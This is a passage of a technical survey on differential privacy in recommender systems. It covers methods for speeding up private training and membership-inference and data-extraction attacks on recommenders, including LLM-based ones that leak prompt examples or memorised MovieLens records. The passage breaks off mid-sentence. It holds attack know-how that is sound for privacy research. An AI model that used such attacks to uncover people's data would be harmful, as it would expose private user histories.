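Sebbar and colleagues also consider AUC less relevant than calibration for bidding models. A company that bids for advertising space needs to know the probability of a click, since that determines how much the space is worth. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged but make the bids too low. Private training could therefore cause an important loss of calibration that the AUC results above don't show.

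### How noise slows training

DP-SGD can also make training too slow to be practical. If an embedding table has five million rows and a batch contains 1,000 impressions that each use one row, ordinary SGD changes at most 1,000 rows. DP-SGD has to draw noise for all five million and write the whole table back to memory. If several machines share the work, they also have to send each other far more data.

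Berlowitz, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *EANA*, measured how much DP-SGD slows training on an industrial model whose embedding tables had five million rows each. The model trained at 232 steps per second with SGD and 1.3 with DP-SGD. At those speeds, 20 million steps, which they mention as a typical length for production training, would take one day with SGD and about six months with DP-SGD.

Clipping also slows training, because DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient. The obvious way to get these lengths is to store every gradient in full, which would take about 320 gigabytes for a batch of 1,024 examples and a model with 78 million parameters. Denison and colleagues avoided this with ghost clipping, which calculates the lengths without storing the gradients.

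For one training example, let a be the input to a layer of the network and b the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weights is the outer product b·aᵀ, whose length is ‖a‖·‖b‖. With 598 inputs and 598 outputs, this length can be computed from 1,196 numbers instead of 357,604. For an embedding table, a contains a single 1 and many zeros, so the length is ‖b‖. Adding the squared lengths for all layers gives the squared length of the whole gradient g. A second pass then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/‖g‖), where C is the clipping threshold. The gradient of the sum of these weighted losses is the sum of the clipped gradients.

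Ghost clipping gives the same sum as ordinary DP-SGD, so the privacy guarantee does not change. With batches of 1,024, Denison and colleagues' model ran at 14.1 steps per second, compared with 14.2 without privacy. But their model was small by industrial standards. *LazyDP* (2024) tested ghost clipping on tables of up to 96 gigabytes and found that its advantage over slower versions of DP-SGD shrank as the tables grew, because it still adds noise to every row and this step came to take up most of the training time.

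### Updating fewer rows

Ghazi and colleagues reduce the noise by choosing which rows to train. Their first algorithm, DP-FEST, selects the most common values of the categorical features before training starts, and adds noise only to the rows for those values. If the frequencies are not public, the selection also has to be private. In their experiments, the selection used an ε of 0.01, which they subtracted from the total privacy budget. The whole procedure keeps an (ε, δ) differential privacy guarantee for each example.

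The second algorithm, DP-AdaFEST, makes a new selection for every batch:

1. It counts how many examples in the batch use each row, after limiting how much any one example can add to the counts.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with multiplier σ₁ to the counts and keeps the rows whose noisy count reaches a threshold.
3. It sets the gradients of the other rows to zero, clips each example's remaining gradient, and adds noise with multiplier σ₂ to the selected rows.

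The noisy counts make it uncertain whether anyone used a selected row. Together, the two kinds of noise provide the same protection as ordinary DP-SGD with multiplier

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If σ₁ is five times σ₂, the gradients need only about 2% more noise than they would without the selection step. DP-AdaFEST therefore also keeps an (ε, δ) guarantee. (Ghazi and colleagues calculated ε for Poisson sampling but shuffled the data in practice, so the true guarantee may be weaker.)

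The computer can draw the random gaps between the few unused rows that pass the threshold by chance, which avoids drawing noise for every unused row. For example, if the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 5 and the threshold is 20, about 160 out of five million unused rows pass. But a row that three examples used has only a 0.03% chance of passing, so rare items receive hardly any training.

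On 45 million Criteo examples, DP-AdaFEST reduced the number of nonzero entries in the embedding gradient by a factor of more than 500,000, with an AUC less than 0.005 below that of DP-SGD. Combining it with DP-FEST raised the factor to more than a million. If the model had about 78 million parameters, like the similar one used by Denison and colleagues, a 500,000-fold reduction would leave at most about 160 numbers, or a handful of rows, to update per step. Most of the table must have stayed close to its random starting values, which suggests that ordinary DP-SGD was not learning much from those rows either. AUC is also a poor measure of what happens to rare websites and advertisements, because they account for few impressions.

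### Adding the noise later

LazyDP still adds noise to every row but postpones it. If no example uses a row for 10,000 steps, its exact value isn't needed during that time, so the noise from all those steps can be added just before the next example uses it. The training program checks the next batch to find which rows it will need, and a small table records when each row last received noise.

Postponing the noise saves memory traffic, but drawing 10,000 random numbers later would still be slow. LazyDP draws one number instead. The sum of n independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation s is also Gaussian, with standard deviation s√n, so a single draw with standard deviation 100s has the same distribution as the sum of the 10,000 draws.

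Once every row has received its outstanding noise, the final model has the same distribution as one trained with ordinary DP-SGD. It therefore has the same average accuracy and the same (ε, δ) guarantee against an attacker who sees only the final model. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who sees the updates during training, because those updates reveal which rows each batch used. This matters in federated training or when the company does not trust the machines that store the model.

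### Adding noise only to the rows in use

EANA, the method of Berlowitz and colleagues, adds noise in each step only to the embedding rows that the batch uses. This keeps the update small, but the training is no longer differentially private. If Ana alone has rated an obscure documentary, as in the earlier example, the documentary's row changes only if her record is in the training data, so anyone who knows the row's starting value can check whether her record was included.

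Popular items are safer because noise from many other people's records helps to hide Ana's. Berlowitz and colleagues prove a privacy bound for a simple linear model trained for one epoch, provided enough records use each coordinate. As the number of records per coordinate grows, the bound gets closer to the one for DP-SGD with the same total noise. It gives no guarantee for a coordinate that only one record uses, such as the documentary's.

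The reported gains in speed come from different models and machines, so the figures below do not rank the methods:

| Method | Guarantee for one example | Gain in speed over DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost clipping | Same as DP-SGD | About 4-fold at a batch size of 32 |
| DP-AdaFEST | (ε, δ), including the choice of rows | 3-fold with 100,000 rows, 177-fold with 10 million |
| LazyDP | Same as DP-SGD if the attacker sees only the final model | 119-fold on average, over a version with ghost clipping |
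| EANA | No general guarantee | 54-fold with five million rows per table |

*LazyDP* also compares its method directly with EANA, which was only a little faster. A company that trains on its own machines and releases only the final model therefore has little reason to choose EANA.

### Measuring memorisation with canaries

Since EANA has no general guarantee, Berlowitz and colleagues measured memorisation directly. They planted artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and compared the trained model's loss on each canary with its loss on similar records that they had not planted. If a canary has the m-th lowest loss among n records, its exposure is

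log₂ n − log₂ m.

With 16,384 records, exposure is 14 for a canary with the lowest loss and 1 for a canary in the middle of the ranking. High exposure means the model has memorised the canary, since nothing else distinguishes it from the records used for comparison.

The first test used MovieLens-20M and a model that predicts a person's next film from the previous 20. Berlowitz and colleagues planted 450 different canaries between 1 and 100 times each, making 9,750 insertions. Without noise, exposure was low for canaries that appeared once or twice and high for those that appeared 50 or 100 times. At a noise multiplier of 0.01, both DP-SGD and EANA greatly reduced the exposure of the frequent canaries. Exposure tended to be slightly higher with EANA than with DP-SGD. At a multiplier of 0.001, both methods protected less, especially EANA. The 0.01 multiplier slightly reduced the precision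 of the recommendations, and the 0.001 multiplier hardly affected it.

The second test used the industrial model with five million rows per table. This model was trained on a year of activity by about 4.6 billion individuals and learned vectors for people, places and other entities for other recommenders to use. Berlowitz and colleagues inserted 10,000 different canaries, some of them 1,000 times, for a total of 1,195,000 insertions. EANA reduced exposure substantially with a multiplier of 0.01, but only slightly with 0.001. Precision fell at 0.01, but they considered it acceptable for later use in recommendation. DP-SGD was too slow to include in the comparison.

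This evidence is valuable because it comes from a real, very large recommender, but it doesn't show how differential privacy performs at ordinary budgets. If the noise multiplier is in units of the clipping norm, as usual, a value of 0.01 gives an ε in the thousands even for DP-SGD. The noise acted more like a regulariser, reducing memorisation of repeated records without providing a meaningful privacy guarantee.

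The test also does not detect EANA's main weakness. Exposure depends on the model's loss on a complete record, whereas an attacker looking for the documentary only needs to see whether one row has changed. Low average exposure for canaries that appear once therefore does not show that a person with unusual tastes is safe.

### Use in live services

There is little public evidence that commercial recommenders are trained with differential privacy. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) states that Google and Meta have used DP-SGD in machine learning services, but does not name a recommender. Berlowitz and colleagues present EANA as a way to make production training feasible, but do not report that any service adopted the resulting model.

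Google's Chrome browser used differential privacy in advertising without private training. According to Sebbar and colleagues, its Protected Audience system compressed information about a user into 12 bits and applied randomised response with ε ≈ 12.9, which changed the information only about 1% of the time. Google had also proposed training bidding models with DP-SGD on a trusted server, but in 2025 this was still at the research stage.

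*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) reports a 53-day trial in which 22 participants received recommendations from a live recommender trained with noise. The catalogue held 8,807 titles. Each device trained a BPR model on its owner's viewing history, clipped the update, added noise with ε = 2 and sent the result to a server, which averaged the updates. Participants clicked on 65% of the recommendations in the standard mode and 62% in a mode that favoured variety. Both modes used the same private training, so comparing them does not show how much the noise reduced accuracy. The paper also does not specify δ, the unit of privacy or whether ε = 2 covers a single update or the whole trial. If it covers a single update, the privacy loss over 53 days could be much larger.

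## Attacks on recommenders trained without protection

Differential privacy is worth the loss of accuracy only if a recommender trained without it leaks enough private information to matter. Reported success rates for published attacks on recommenders go up to 99%, but many of these figures depend heavily on how the experiment treats people who were not in the training data.

### The first user-level attack

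Zhang and colleagues' attack compares a person's history with the 100 items the service now recommends to them. The researchers assume that a recommender trained on someone's history will recommend items similar to those in it.

To compare the two lists, the attacker needs a vector for each item. The service keeps its vectors secret, so the attacker obtains substitutes by factorising a separate table of ratings. The attacker then subtracts the average vector of the recommended items from the average vector of the items in the person's history. Suppose somebody has watched only thrillers with the vector (2, 0) from the toy table. If the service recommends mostly thrillers, with an average of (1.8, 0.2), the difference is (0.2, −0.2). If it recommends a mixture with an average of (1, 1), the difference is (1, −1), which suggests that the service did not train on this history.

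To learn which differences indicate membership, the attacker trains a shadow recommender, an imitation of the target, on other people's data. The attacker knows who is in that data, so can use the shadow's users as labelled examples to train a small neural network. The attacker then applies this network to users of the real service.

Zhang and colleagues attacked NCF, a latent factor model (a form of matrix factorisation) and an item-based recommender, which suggests items similar to those a person has already used. The table gives the attack's AUC for distinguishing members from non-members when the attacker knew the target's algorithm and had data from the same source. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

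| Dataset | Item-based | Latent factor model | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.926 | 0.775 | 0.987 |
| Last.fm | 0.939 | 0.777 | 0.916 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.998 |

The attack was less reliable when the attacker imitated the wrong algorithm. On MovieLens, the AUC then ranged from 0.670 to 0.976. On the music data, attacks using a shadow recommender built with NCF performed at about chance level against the other two recommenders, with AUCs of about 0.5. Reducing the number of visible recommendations from 100 to 20 also lowered the AUC against the item-based recommender on MovieLens from 0.998 to 0.764.

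### Generic lists for non-members

In all these tests, the non-members were the newcomers described earlier, who all received the same list of popular items. An attacker could recognise them without knowing their histories, because two people with identical lists are almost certainly both non-members.

Popularity randomisation, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, is good evidence that the attack mostly detects these generic lists. Instead of giving every non-member the 100 most popular items, the service draws 100 at random from the 1,000 most popular. This changes neither the trained model nor the members' lists, so the model contains as much information about its members as before. Yet the attack's AUC fell from 0.871 to 0.500 against the latent factor model on MovieLens, and from 0.987 to 0.576 against NCF on the music data. The item-based recommender remained more exposed,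 with an AUC of 0.812 on the music data.

In one test, popularity randomisation reduced the accuracy of the recommendations by only 2%. But an attacker who knows the popularity ranking could still look for items outside the top 1,000, which only members would receive. The defence also requires a generic list to randomise, but many services instead personalise recommendations for new customers using their age, location or first few clicks.

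### Later user-level attacks

*Debiasing Learning for Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents DL-MIA, a method meant to improve the attack when the shadow recommender is a poor imitation of the target. It uses a variational autoencoder to separate the features the two recommenders share from those specific to one of them. It also gives less weight to difference vectors that seem inaccurate, since the attacker's substitute item vectors can differ greatly from the service's own. Neither change deals with the generic lists.

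An attacker can also do without a shadow recommender. Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, register a new account with no history and record what the service recommends to it. For each target, they calculate two distances between average item vectors:

α₁ = distance from the target's recommendations to the empty account's recommendations

α₂ = distance from the target's recommendations to the target's history

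If α₁ is larger than α₂, the attacker answers "member". Over fifteen combinations of recommender and dataset, this rule was right 62% to 99% of the time. It took under four seconds on average, compared with 2.7 hours for DL-MIA. Chi and colleagues repeated the earlier attacks on MovieLens without knowledge of the target's algorithm or data. Under these conditions, the attack of Zhang and colleagues was 40% to 67% accurate, and DL-MIA was 34% to 98% accurate.

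On two of the three datasets, the shadow-free attack never classified a non-member as a member. The design of the test probably explains this. If a non-member receives exactly the same list as the empty account, α₁ is zero and the rule cannot classify them as a member. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack relies on the service giving popular items to new users.

In their 2026 paper, Chi and colleagues address this limitation by attacking hybrid recommenders, which use both a person's history and attributes such as age, gender and occupation. These systems can personalise recommendations even for somebody with no history. The attacker makes two requests, one with the target's history and attributes and one with the attributes alone. The second produces a reference list. The attacker then calculates

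ρ = (distance from recommendations to history) / (distance from recommendations to reference list)

and answers "member" if ρ is below 1. The table shows the results for two hybrid recommenders, DropoutNet and Heater. The last column gives the result for the original attack of Zhang and colleagues on the same systems.

| Target | Accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR, original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
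| DropoutNet, MovieLens-1M | 93% | 99.8% | 24.6% |
| DropoutNet, MovieLens-100K | 91% | 68.9% | 21.3% |
| Heater, MovieLens-1M | 84% | 97.8% | 25.1% |
| Heater, MovieLens-100K | 75% | 56.1% | 3.2% |

The original attack had an accuracy of 49% to 55%, which Chi and colleagues describe as almost equal to random guessing. But at a 1% false positive rate, it found more than the 1% of members that guessing would find, so it could still distinguish some members from non-members. Its default threshold was probably wrong for these systems.

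It is less clear what the new attack detects. A hybrid recommender takes a person's history as an input, and a good one should recommend items similar to those in the history even if it never trained on it. The attack would then wrongly classify that person as a member. Chi and colleagues do not describe how they chose their non-members, or whether the recommender had those people's histories when it produced their lists. If it did not, a non-member's recommendations would be the same as the reference list, the denominator of ρ would be zero, and the attack would automatically be right. The results may therefore show that an attacker can tell whether a service used someone's history to make recommendations, not whether it trained on that history.

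None of these user-level experiments clearly tests established customers who have opted out of training but still receive recommendations based on their own history.

### Testing a single interaction

A better test compares models trained with and without the same record. *RecPS* (He, Gu and Chen, 2025) does this for single interactions with an attack called RecLiRA. It adapts the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), a strong membership test for classifiers. LiRA compares how likely a model's output is if the record was in the training data with how likely it is if the record was not.

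RecLiRA uses a cheaper version that estimates only the second of these. The tester trains about 500 shadow models, each on a random half of the interactions, so any given interaction is in the training data of about 250 of them. If a model predicts that Ana would watch a film with probability p, the test converts p into a measure of confidence:

q = |2p − 1| and φ = ln( q / (1 − q) ).

A prediction of 0.6 gives φ = −1.4, and a prediction of 0.95 gives φ = 2.2. The tester fits a bell curve to the values of φ for interactions that were not in training, and calculates how much of the curve lies below the value for Ana's interaction. If the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a φ of 2.2 is higher than 98.6% of it, which suggests that the model trained on this interaction. (The formula gives the same φ for p = 0.05 as for p = 0.95, so a model that is confident Ana would not watch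 the film also looks as if it trained on her having watched it.)

The privacy score for an interaction is ln(TPR/FPR) at the threshold that maximises it. Suppose that, at this threshold, the attack correctly flags 100 of the 250 models trained on Ana's interaction and wrongly flags one of the 250 trained without it. The TPR is 40%, the FPR is 0.4% and the score is ln 100, or 4.6. Differential privacy for single interactions keeps this score at or below ε when δ is negligible, so a model trained with ε = 1 could not have a true score of 4.6.

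He and colleagues tested RecLiRA on NCF and LightGCN, a recommender that refines each user's vector using the vectors of linked items, and each item's vector using those of linked users. They used MovieLens-1M and two Amazon datasets, one on digital music and one on beauty products. RecLiRA had an AUC above 0.9 for every combination of model and dataset, and about 0.99 on the Amazon datasets. It did much better than an adapted version of MINER, the earlier interaction-level attack by Zhong and colleagues.

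The average score of each user's interactions ranged from 4.06 to 4.97, which corresponds to a TPR 58 to 144 times the FPR. The top 10–20% of users had much higher scores than the rest, and the bottom 10–20% had much lower ones. LightGCN had higher scores than NCF, and its HR@100 was also 10–20% better. These averages do not measure how easily an attacker could detect a user's whole history, which can be much easier than detecting one interaction.

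The exact scores are uncertain because they depend on very few errors. With 250 models in each group, the smallest FPR above zero is 0.4%, so no score can exceed ln 250, or about 5.5, however exposed the interaction is. One false alarm among 250 models is also consistent with a true FPR of about 2%, which would lower a score by 1.7. Even then, these scores would be well above what differential privacy allows at ε = 1.

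The AUCs are more doubtful because the paper mentions training the target and shadow models on different users, which does not fit its description of scoring the same interaction across all models. NCF cannot make a meaningful prediction for a user it never trained on. If the non-member interactions came from such users, the attack could have succeeded by detecting that the user was absent from the training data.

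RecLiRA also assumes a stronger attacker than an ordinary customer. It was designed for a service that wants to measure its own risk. The service has the training data, can read the exact probabilities and has enough computing power to train 500 models. An outsider who sees only recommendation lists would have much less information.

### Which interactions are most exposed

He and colleagues do not report separate scores for rare and popular items, which could show which leak more. The AUC was highest on the two Amazon datasets, which have about 3 and 8 interactions per item before filtering, compared with 270 on MovieLens. This fits the theory that an interaction is easier to detect when few others involve the same item. However, the datasets differ in other ways, and Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern for an attacker who sees only lists.

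He and colleagues tested what happens when the most exposed people withdraw their data. Removing the 5% of users with the highest scores from the music data lowered HR@100 by 37% for NCF and 11% for LightGCN. Removing only the most exposed 70% of those users' interactions brought all of their scores below the original cut-off, with smaller accuracy losses of 16% and 10%. Showing that the most exposed records are also the most useful would require a comparison with removing 5% of users at random.

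Deleting some people's data can also expose others, because a record is easier to detect when the data contains fewer similar records. The effect was tiny in these tests. After the top 5% of users left, the remaining users' scores changed by at most 0.03, and most stayed the same or fell.

### Membership, preference and past behaviour

Suppose a recommender gives Ana a 95% chance of watching a thriller that she has already watched. If models trained without that interaction also predict 95%, the prediction comes from her other ratings and from people with similar tastes, and her interaction score would be close to zero. If those models predict only 30%, the interaction itself raised the prediction, and an attacker may be able to detect it. An attack that uses only the final prediction cannot distinguish the two cases.

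The same problem affects attacks that compare a person's history with their recommendations. The survey by He and colleagues points out that two people with similar histories may receive similar recommendations even when the service trained on only one of them, and that popular items appear in many lists. A close match between Ana's history and her recommendations is therefore weak evidence that she was in the training data.

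Recommendations can also reveal what somebody has done, whether or not the service trained on it. *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure* (Xin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees ten items that a service showed to a person and tries to name the five items the person clicked just before. Companies often guard click histories but share records of what they displayed more widely, for instance between departments. The attacker trains a neural network on other users' displayed items, paired with their earlier clicks, then applies it to new people.

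With ten guesses for each of the five clicks, the best version recovered 87.7% of the clicks on MIND, a news dataset, and 23.6% on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. On average, these guesses, up to 50 in total, included 4.4 of the five clicks on MIND and 1.2 on Zhihu. Random guessing would find less than 0.2% of the clicks on either site, so the displayed items clearly help. But most of the guesses are wrong, and some of the success on MIND may come from guessing popular news stories.

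Private training does not stop a person's own recommendations from revealing information about their history, so Xin and colleagues replace some of the displayed items. On Zhihu, replacing a random 20% with items drawn from the whole catalogue reduced the leakage by about 40% and kept about 80% of the accuracy. Replacing the items least similar to the person's history preserved more accuracy, but those items also reveal less about that history.

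### Recovering training records

None of the membership attacks above recovers unknown training records from a conventional recommender. The canary tests on EANA come closer, but the testers already had the records they were looking for. Xin and colleagues recover past clicks from what a service displays, without extracting anything from its training data. There is therefore very little evidence on how much of the training set an attacker could extract from an ordinary matrix factorisation model, NCF or click predictor.

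There is more evidence for large language models, which some services now use to make recommendations. These models train on large amounts of web text, and copies of MovieLens-1M are easy to find online. The dataset's text files have one record per line, so researchers can check whether a model reproduces the records. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Dario Di Palma and colleagues in which GPT-4o reproduced 80.8% of the film records and Llama 3.3 70B reproduced 7.7%.

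The 2026 study used much smaller Llama models and searched for better prompts automatically. A language model generated 100 candidate prompts, the researchers tested how many records each one recovered, and the language model used the best ones to generate new candidates. This method recovered up to 18% of film records from the one-billion-parameter Llama model and 26% from the three-billion-parameter one. The earlier study's handwritten prompts recovered only 2–3% from the same models.

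A film record contains only an identifier, a title and genres, so reproducing it reveals nothing about any viewer. The automatic search recovered less than 0.1% of the records of users and their ratings. Colacicco and colleagues suggest that language models have difficulty with these records because they are mostly numbers with little meaning outside the dataset. However, the handwritten prompts had recovered 11–13% of user records and about 6% of ratings, and the newer study does not explain the difference.

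He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, gave language models all but one of a MovieLens user's interactions and asked for the missing one. The models were right for 0.03% to 0.22% of users. A random guess among about 3,700 films would be right about 0.03% of the time, and a guess at a popular film would be right more often, so these results are not evidence of memorisation.

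MovieLens-1M is also unusual because it is public and appears in many places online. A company's private purchase records would not normally be in a language model's training data unless the company trained the model on them. The more immediate problem for researchers is that a language model may have been trained on the test data, which would make its recommendations look more accurate than they are.

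### Histories in prompts

A service can use a language model as a recommender without training it on customer data. The service puts a few customers' histories and recommendations in the prompt as examples, and the model follows their pattern for the current user. In tests by He and colleagues, an attacker tried to find out whether a particular person was one of the examples. The attacker knew that person's history and earlier recommendations but saw only the model's output.

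In the first attack, the attacker sends an ordinary request with the person's history and counts how many of the recommended items match the earlier recommendations. A model whose prompt includes that history and those recommendations as an example tends to repeat the recommendations. The second attack replaces some of the history with very different items. If the recommendations hardly change, the model is probably following the original example.

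He et al. drew the people in the prompt and those outside it from the same pool of users, so generic lists could not reveal who was in the prompt, as they had in the early user-level experiments. Both attacks worked well on six open language models, including some with more than 100 billion parameters. Comparing histories with recommendations, a method adapted from earlier attacks, did not work.

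Asking the model whether it had seen a user with a certain history was also surprisingly effective, but an instruction not to answer such questions stopped that attack almost completely. Telling the model to vary its recommendations, or using a second model to reject output that resembled the examples, helped against the other two attacks only in some cases. He and colleagues suggest creating the prompt's examples with differential privacy. This would limit what the prompt reveals about any one customer, but they expect it to make the recommendations less useful.

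## Differential privacy and regularisation tested against the same attack

Zhong and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of DP-SGD and regularisation, testing both on the same recommender with the same data and the same attack. For the same reduction in the attack's accuracy, their regulariser lowered the recommender's hit rate by 14%, while DP-SGD lowered it by 92%. However, these two percentages are hard to interpret because the attack can succeed without detecting a training record.

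### How MINER detects an interaction

With their attack, MINER, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular pair, such as Ana and a certain book, was in the training data. The attacker sees only the items the service recommends to Ana. Like the user-level attack of Zhang and colleagues, MINER relies on similarity. A book that closely resembles the recommended items is more likely to have been paired with Ana in the training data.

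The attacker gets a vector for every book from a shadow recommender, trained on other people's interactions, the target's recommendations and a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts that link items to things such as authors and genres. The knowledge graph mainly helps with rare books, because few interactions involve them. For a candidate book i and a recommended book j at rank r, the attacker calculates

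d(e_i, e_j) / log₂(r + 1),

where e_i and e_j are the shadow recommender's vectors and d is a distance. MINER measures distance in four ways, so a list of 20 recommendations gives 80 numbers for each candidate.

Two small neural networks turn these numbers into an answer. One is trained on interactions in their natural proportions, so most of its examples involve popular items. The other is trained on a sample with roughly equal numbers of interactions with popular (head) and less popular (tail) items. Without the second network, accuracy on tail interactions fell from 78% to 54%.

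Zhong and colleagues tested the defences mainly on CKE, a recommender that combines collaborative filtering with a knowledge graph, trained on Amazon book data. On a balanced test, the MINER attack was right 82% of the time, compared with 70% for an interaction-level version of Zhang and colleagues' attack and 61% for a white-box attack that used the recommender's item vectors. MINER did almost as well (81%) when its shadow data came from a music service.

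MINER performed much worse at a low false positive rate. At a rate of 5%, it found only 15% of members, so three out of four of its positive predictions were correct. At the usual threshold, its accuracy of 82% implies that at least 73% were correct. A stricter threshold therefore made its positive predictions hardly more reliable, if at all, and an attacker who wanted to be sure about a few people would gain little from using one.

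### Training against a simulated attacker

RGL, the adversarial regulariser mentioned earlier, trains its simulated attacker on the service's own data. For each interaction, this attacker outputs a probability that the interaction is a member. The recommender then minimises

total loss = recommendation loss + λ · KL(P₊‖P₋),

where P₊ and P₋ are the simulated attacker's output distributions for members and non-members. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical.

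Suppose the simulated attacker assigns members an 80% probability of membership and non-members 30%. The KL divergence is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53, and with λ = 0.4 the penalty adds 0.21 to the loss. If training changes the recommender so that the probabilities become 60% and 50%, the penalty falls to 0.008. Training therefore makes the two groups look as similar as it can without greatly increasing the recommendation loss.

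With λ = 0.4 and MINER itself as the simulated attacker, RGL reduced MINER's accuracy by 37.9%, to about 0.51, and the hit rate by 12.7%. When the simulated attacker was a simple linear model that used only two of the four distances, RGL reduced MINER's accuracy by 29.4%, to about 0.58, and the hit rate by 10.9%.

RGL protected head interactions better than tail interactions. This is a drawback because Zhong and colleagues designed their attack around the idea that tail interactions are more sensitive.

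### The comparison with noise

The paper compares RGL with three other defences. The first was DP-SGD, with ε values of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. The second added random noise directly to the item vectors. The third was a penalty on embedding drift, which discourages item vectors from changing much from one epoch to the next.

Each defence has its own settings, so Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of each and compared how much the hit rate fell at the same "defence effectiveness", which they define as the relative fall in attack accuracy. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60, for example, counts as 25%. At 40% effectiveness, the hit rate fell by 14% with RGL, 58% with noisy item vectors and 92% with DP-SGD. They show the drift penalty's results only as a curve, which was also worse than RGL's.

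A 40% reduction takes MINER's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.49, which is no better than tossing a coin. The comparison therefore shows how much each defence reduced recommendation accuracy when it stopped MINER completely. Elsewhere the paper gives RGL's best result on these data as a 37% reduction, to an accuracy of 0.52, so the match at 40% may be approximate. A service that only wanted to make the attack less reliable would need the same comparison at smaller reductions in MINER's accuracy.

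### Membership or taste

The non-members in MINER's test are user-item pairs that never interacted, such as a thriller reader and a gardening book she has never opened. MINER can therefore score well by predicting users' tastes, without detecting whether a record was in the training data.

Suppose MINER labelled 82% of people's books as members when the books were in the training data, and 80% of the same books when they were not. Its accuracy as a membership test would be 51%, and differential privacy would limit only the two-point difference between those rates. MINER could still score 82% in the published experiment, where the non-members are mostly books that don't suit the user.

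Zhong and colleagues do not report a test on recommenders trained with and without the same record, so we don't know how much of MINER's success comes from users' taste rather than from memorisation. The result with music data suggests that a large share comes from taste. A classifier trained on music listeners can hardly learn how a particular book recommender memorises its data, but it can learn that people's choices resemble their recommendations.

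This would explain much of DP-SGD's poor result. MINER drops to chance only if Ana's recommendations stop resembling the books she reads, and DP-SGD can do that only by adding so much noise that the recommender barely works. Even a perfectly private recommender, whose output did not depend on any single interaction, would fail the test if it gave good recommendations.

RGL's result is harder to explain. The recommender kept 86% of its hit rate, so its lists still contained many of the held-out books that people had chosen. An attacker should still be able to use such lists to tell a person's books from random ones. Some hits may come from popular books that suit almost everybody, but the attack test used equal numbers of head and tail interactions, so popularity alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

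More likely, RGL changed the lists in a way that MINER's classifier did not recognise. An attacker who knew about the defence could also train the shadow recommender with RGL and learn what protected lists look like. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the defender knew about the attack, but they do not report testing an attacker who knew about the defence.

RGL's simulated attacker also learns from different non-members than the real attacker. Its non-members are real interactions from the recommender's test data. Like the training interactions, they suit the user's taste, so telling the two apart is much closer to true membership inference. RGL may therefore reduce memorisation, but MINER is a poor way to measure this.

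Using test data in training could also inflate RGL's hit rate. The penalty pushes the recommender to treat test interactions like training interactions. If the hit rate is measured on the same test interactions, some of the interactions the recommender is scored on have influenced its training. The paper does not mention a separate set of interactions for measuring accuracy.

### Settings for the noise

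For DP-SGD, the paper gives the values of ε but no δ, clipping norm, batch size or unit of privacy. It takes the recommender's settings from earlier work and does not mention retuning them for private training. Denison and colleagues found that reusing settings in this way made their click predictor much less accurate.

The Amazon dataset is also difficult for DP-SGD because it has only about 10 interactions per user and 30 per book, so most books have the same problem as the rarely rated films described earlier. Ordinary DP-SGD also adds noise to the vectors CKE learns for the 88,572 entities in the knowledge graph, although these vectors represent public facts.

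Parsarad and Wagner's private NCF lost less than 10% of its accuracy at ε ≈ 1, so a loss of 92% is not typical of DP-SGD. Their data, model and accuracy measure were different, but the gap is too wide to treat either figure as the accuracy loss to expect from DP-SGD.

The other two defences were also at a disadvantage. The noise added to each item vector had a standard deviation of at least 1.4 in each of 64 dimensions, so its typical length was at least about 11, which probably exceeds the length of most item vectors. The drift penalty was designed for an attacker who watches the updates during training, whereas MINER uses only the final recommendations. The penalty keeps movement small within each epoch, but item vectors can still move a long way over many epochs.

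### Why the results still matter

Zhong and colleagues test an attacker who can see only recommendation lists, which is realistic because most outsiders can see nothing else. MINER was still at least 75% accurate with only 20 recommendations per user.

The distinction between membership and taste also matters less to the victim than it does in theory, because a patient whose illness an attacker correctly infers suffers the same harm whether the clue came from the patient's own record or from those of similar patients. Differential privacy does not prevent such inferences. RGL blocked one way of making them with a modest loss of accuracy, so operators concerned about them have a reason to try it.

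The loss of accuracy with DP-SGD is also real, and an engineer who added it to an existing recommender with sparse data and default settings could well get a similar result. But the experiment shows only that RGL defeats an attack it was trained to defeat, in a test that does not separate membership in the training data from users' tastes. It does not establish that RGL protects training records as well as DP-SGD while losing less than a sixth as much accuracy.

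### Noise and a penalty on updates from phones

The drift penalty comes from an earlier comparison on federated recommenders, *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies a server that follows the training procedure but tries to learn which items each phone's owner has chosen. Each phone keeps its user vector private, trains on its owner's real interactions plus four random items with no recorded interaction for each real one, and sends the updated item vectors to the server. The server can see which item vectors changed, but not which fifth of them belong to real interactions.

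The attack works by repeated guessing:

1. The server guesses at random which of the changed items were real interactions.
2. It trains an imitation of the phone's model on these guesses.
3. It compares the imitation's item vectors with the ones the phone sent, and accepts the guesses for the 20% of items whose vectors are closest.
4. It guesses again for the remaining items, and repeats the process until it has labelled enough of them.

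In a preliminary test, the server knew every label except one. It compared item vectors to infer the missing label and was right 94% to 99.9% of the time for a federated version of NCF and 80% to 91% for a federated version of LightGCN.

This is a better test of leakage than MINER's, because training uses the blanks as well as the real interactions, and the server examines an update that came from one person's data. Changing a label therefore changes the update. The attack still identifies what somebody chose rather than whether a record was in the data, but here the two are nearly the same.

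Yuan and colleagues compared two defences. In the first, each phone adds Gaussian noise to its item vectors before sending them. They call this local differential privacy, but the phones do not clip their updates and the paper states no ε, so the noise gives no formal guarantee. In the second, each phone minimises

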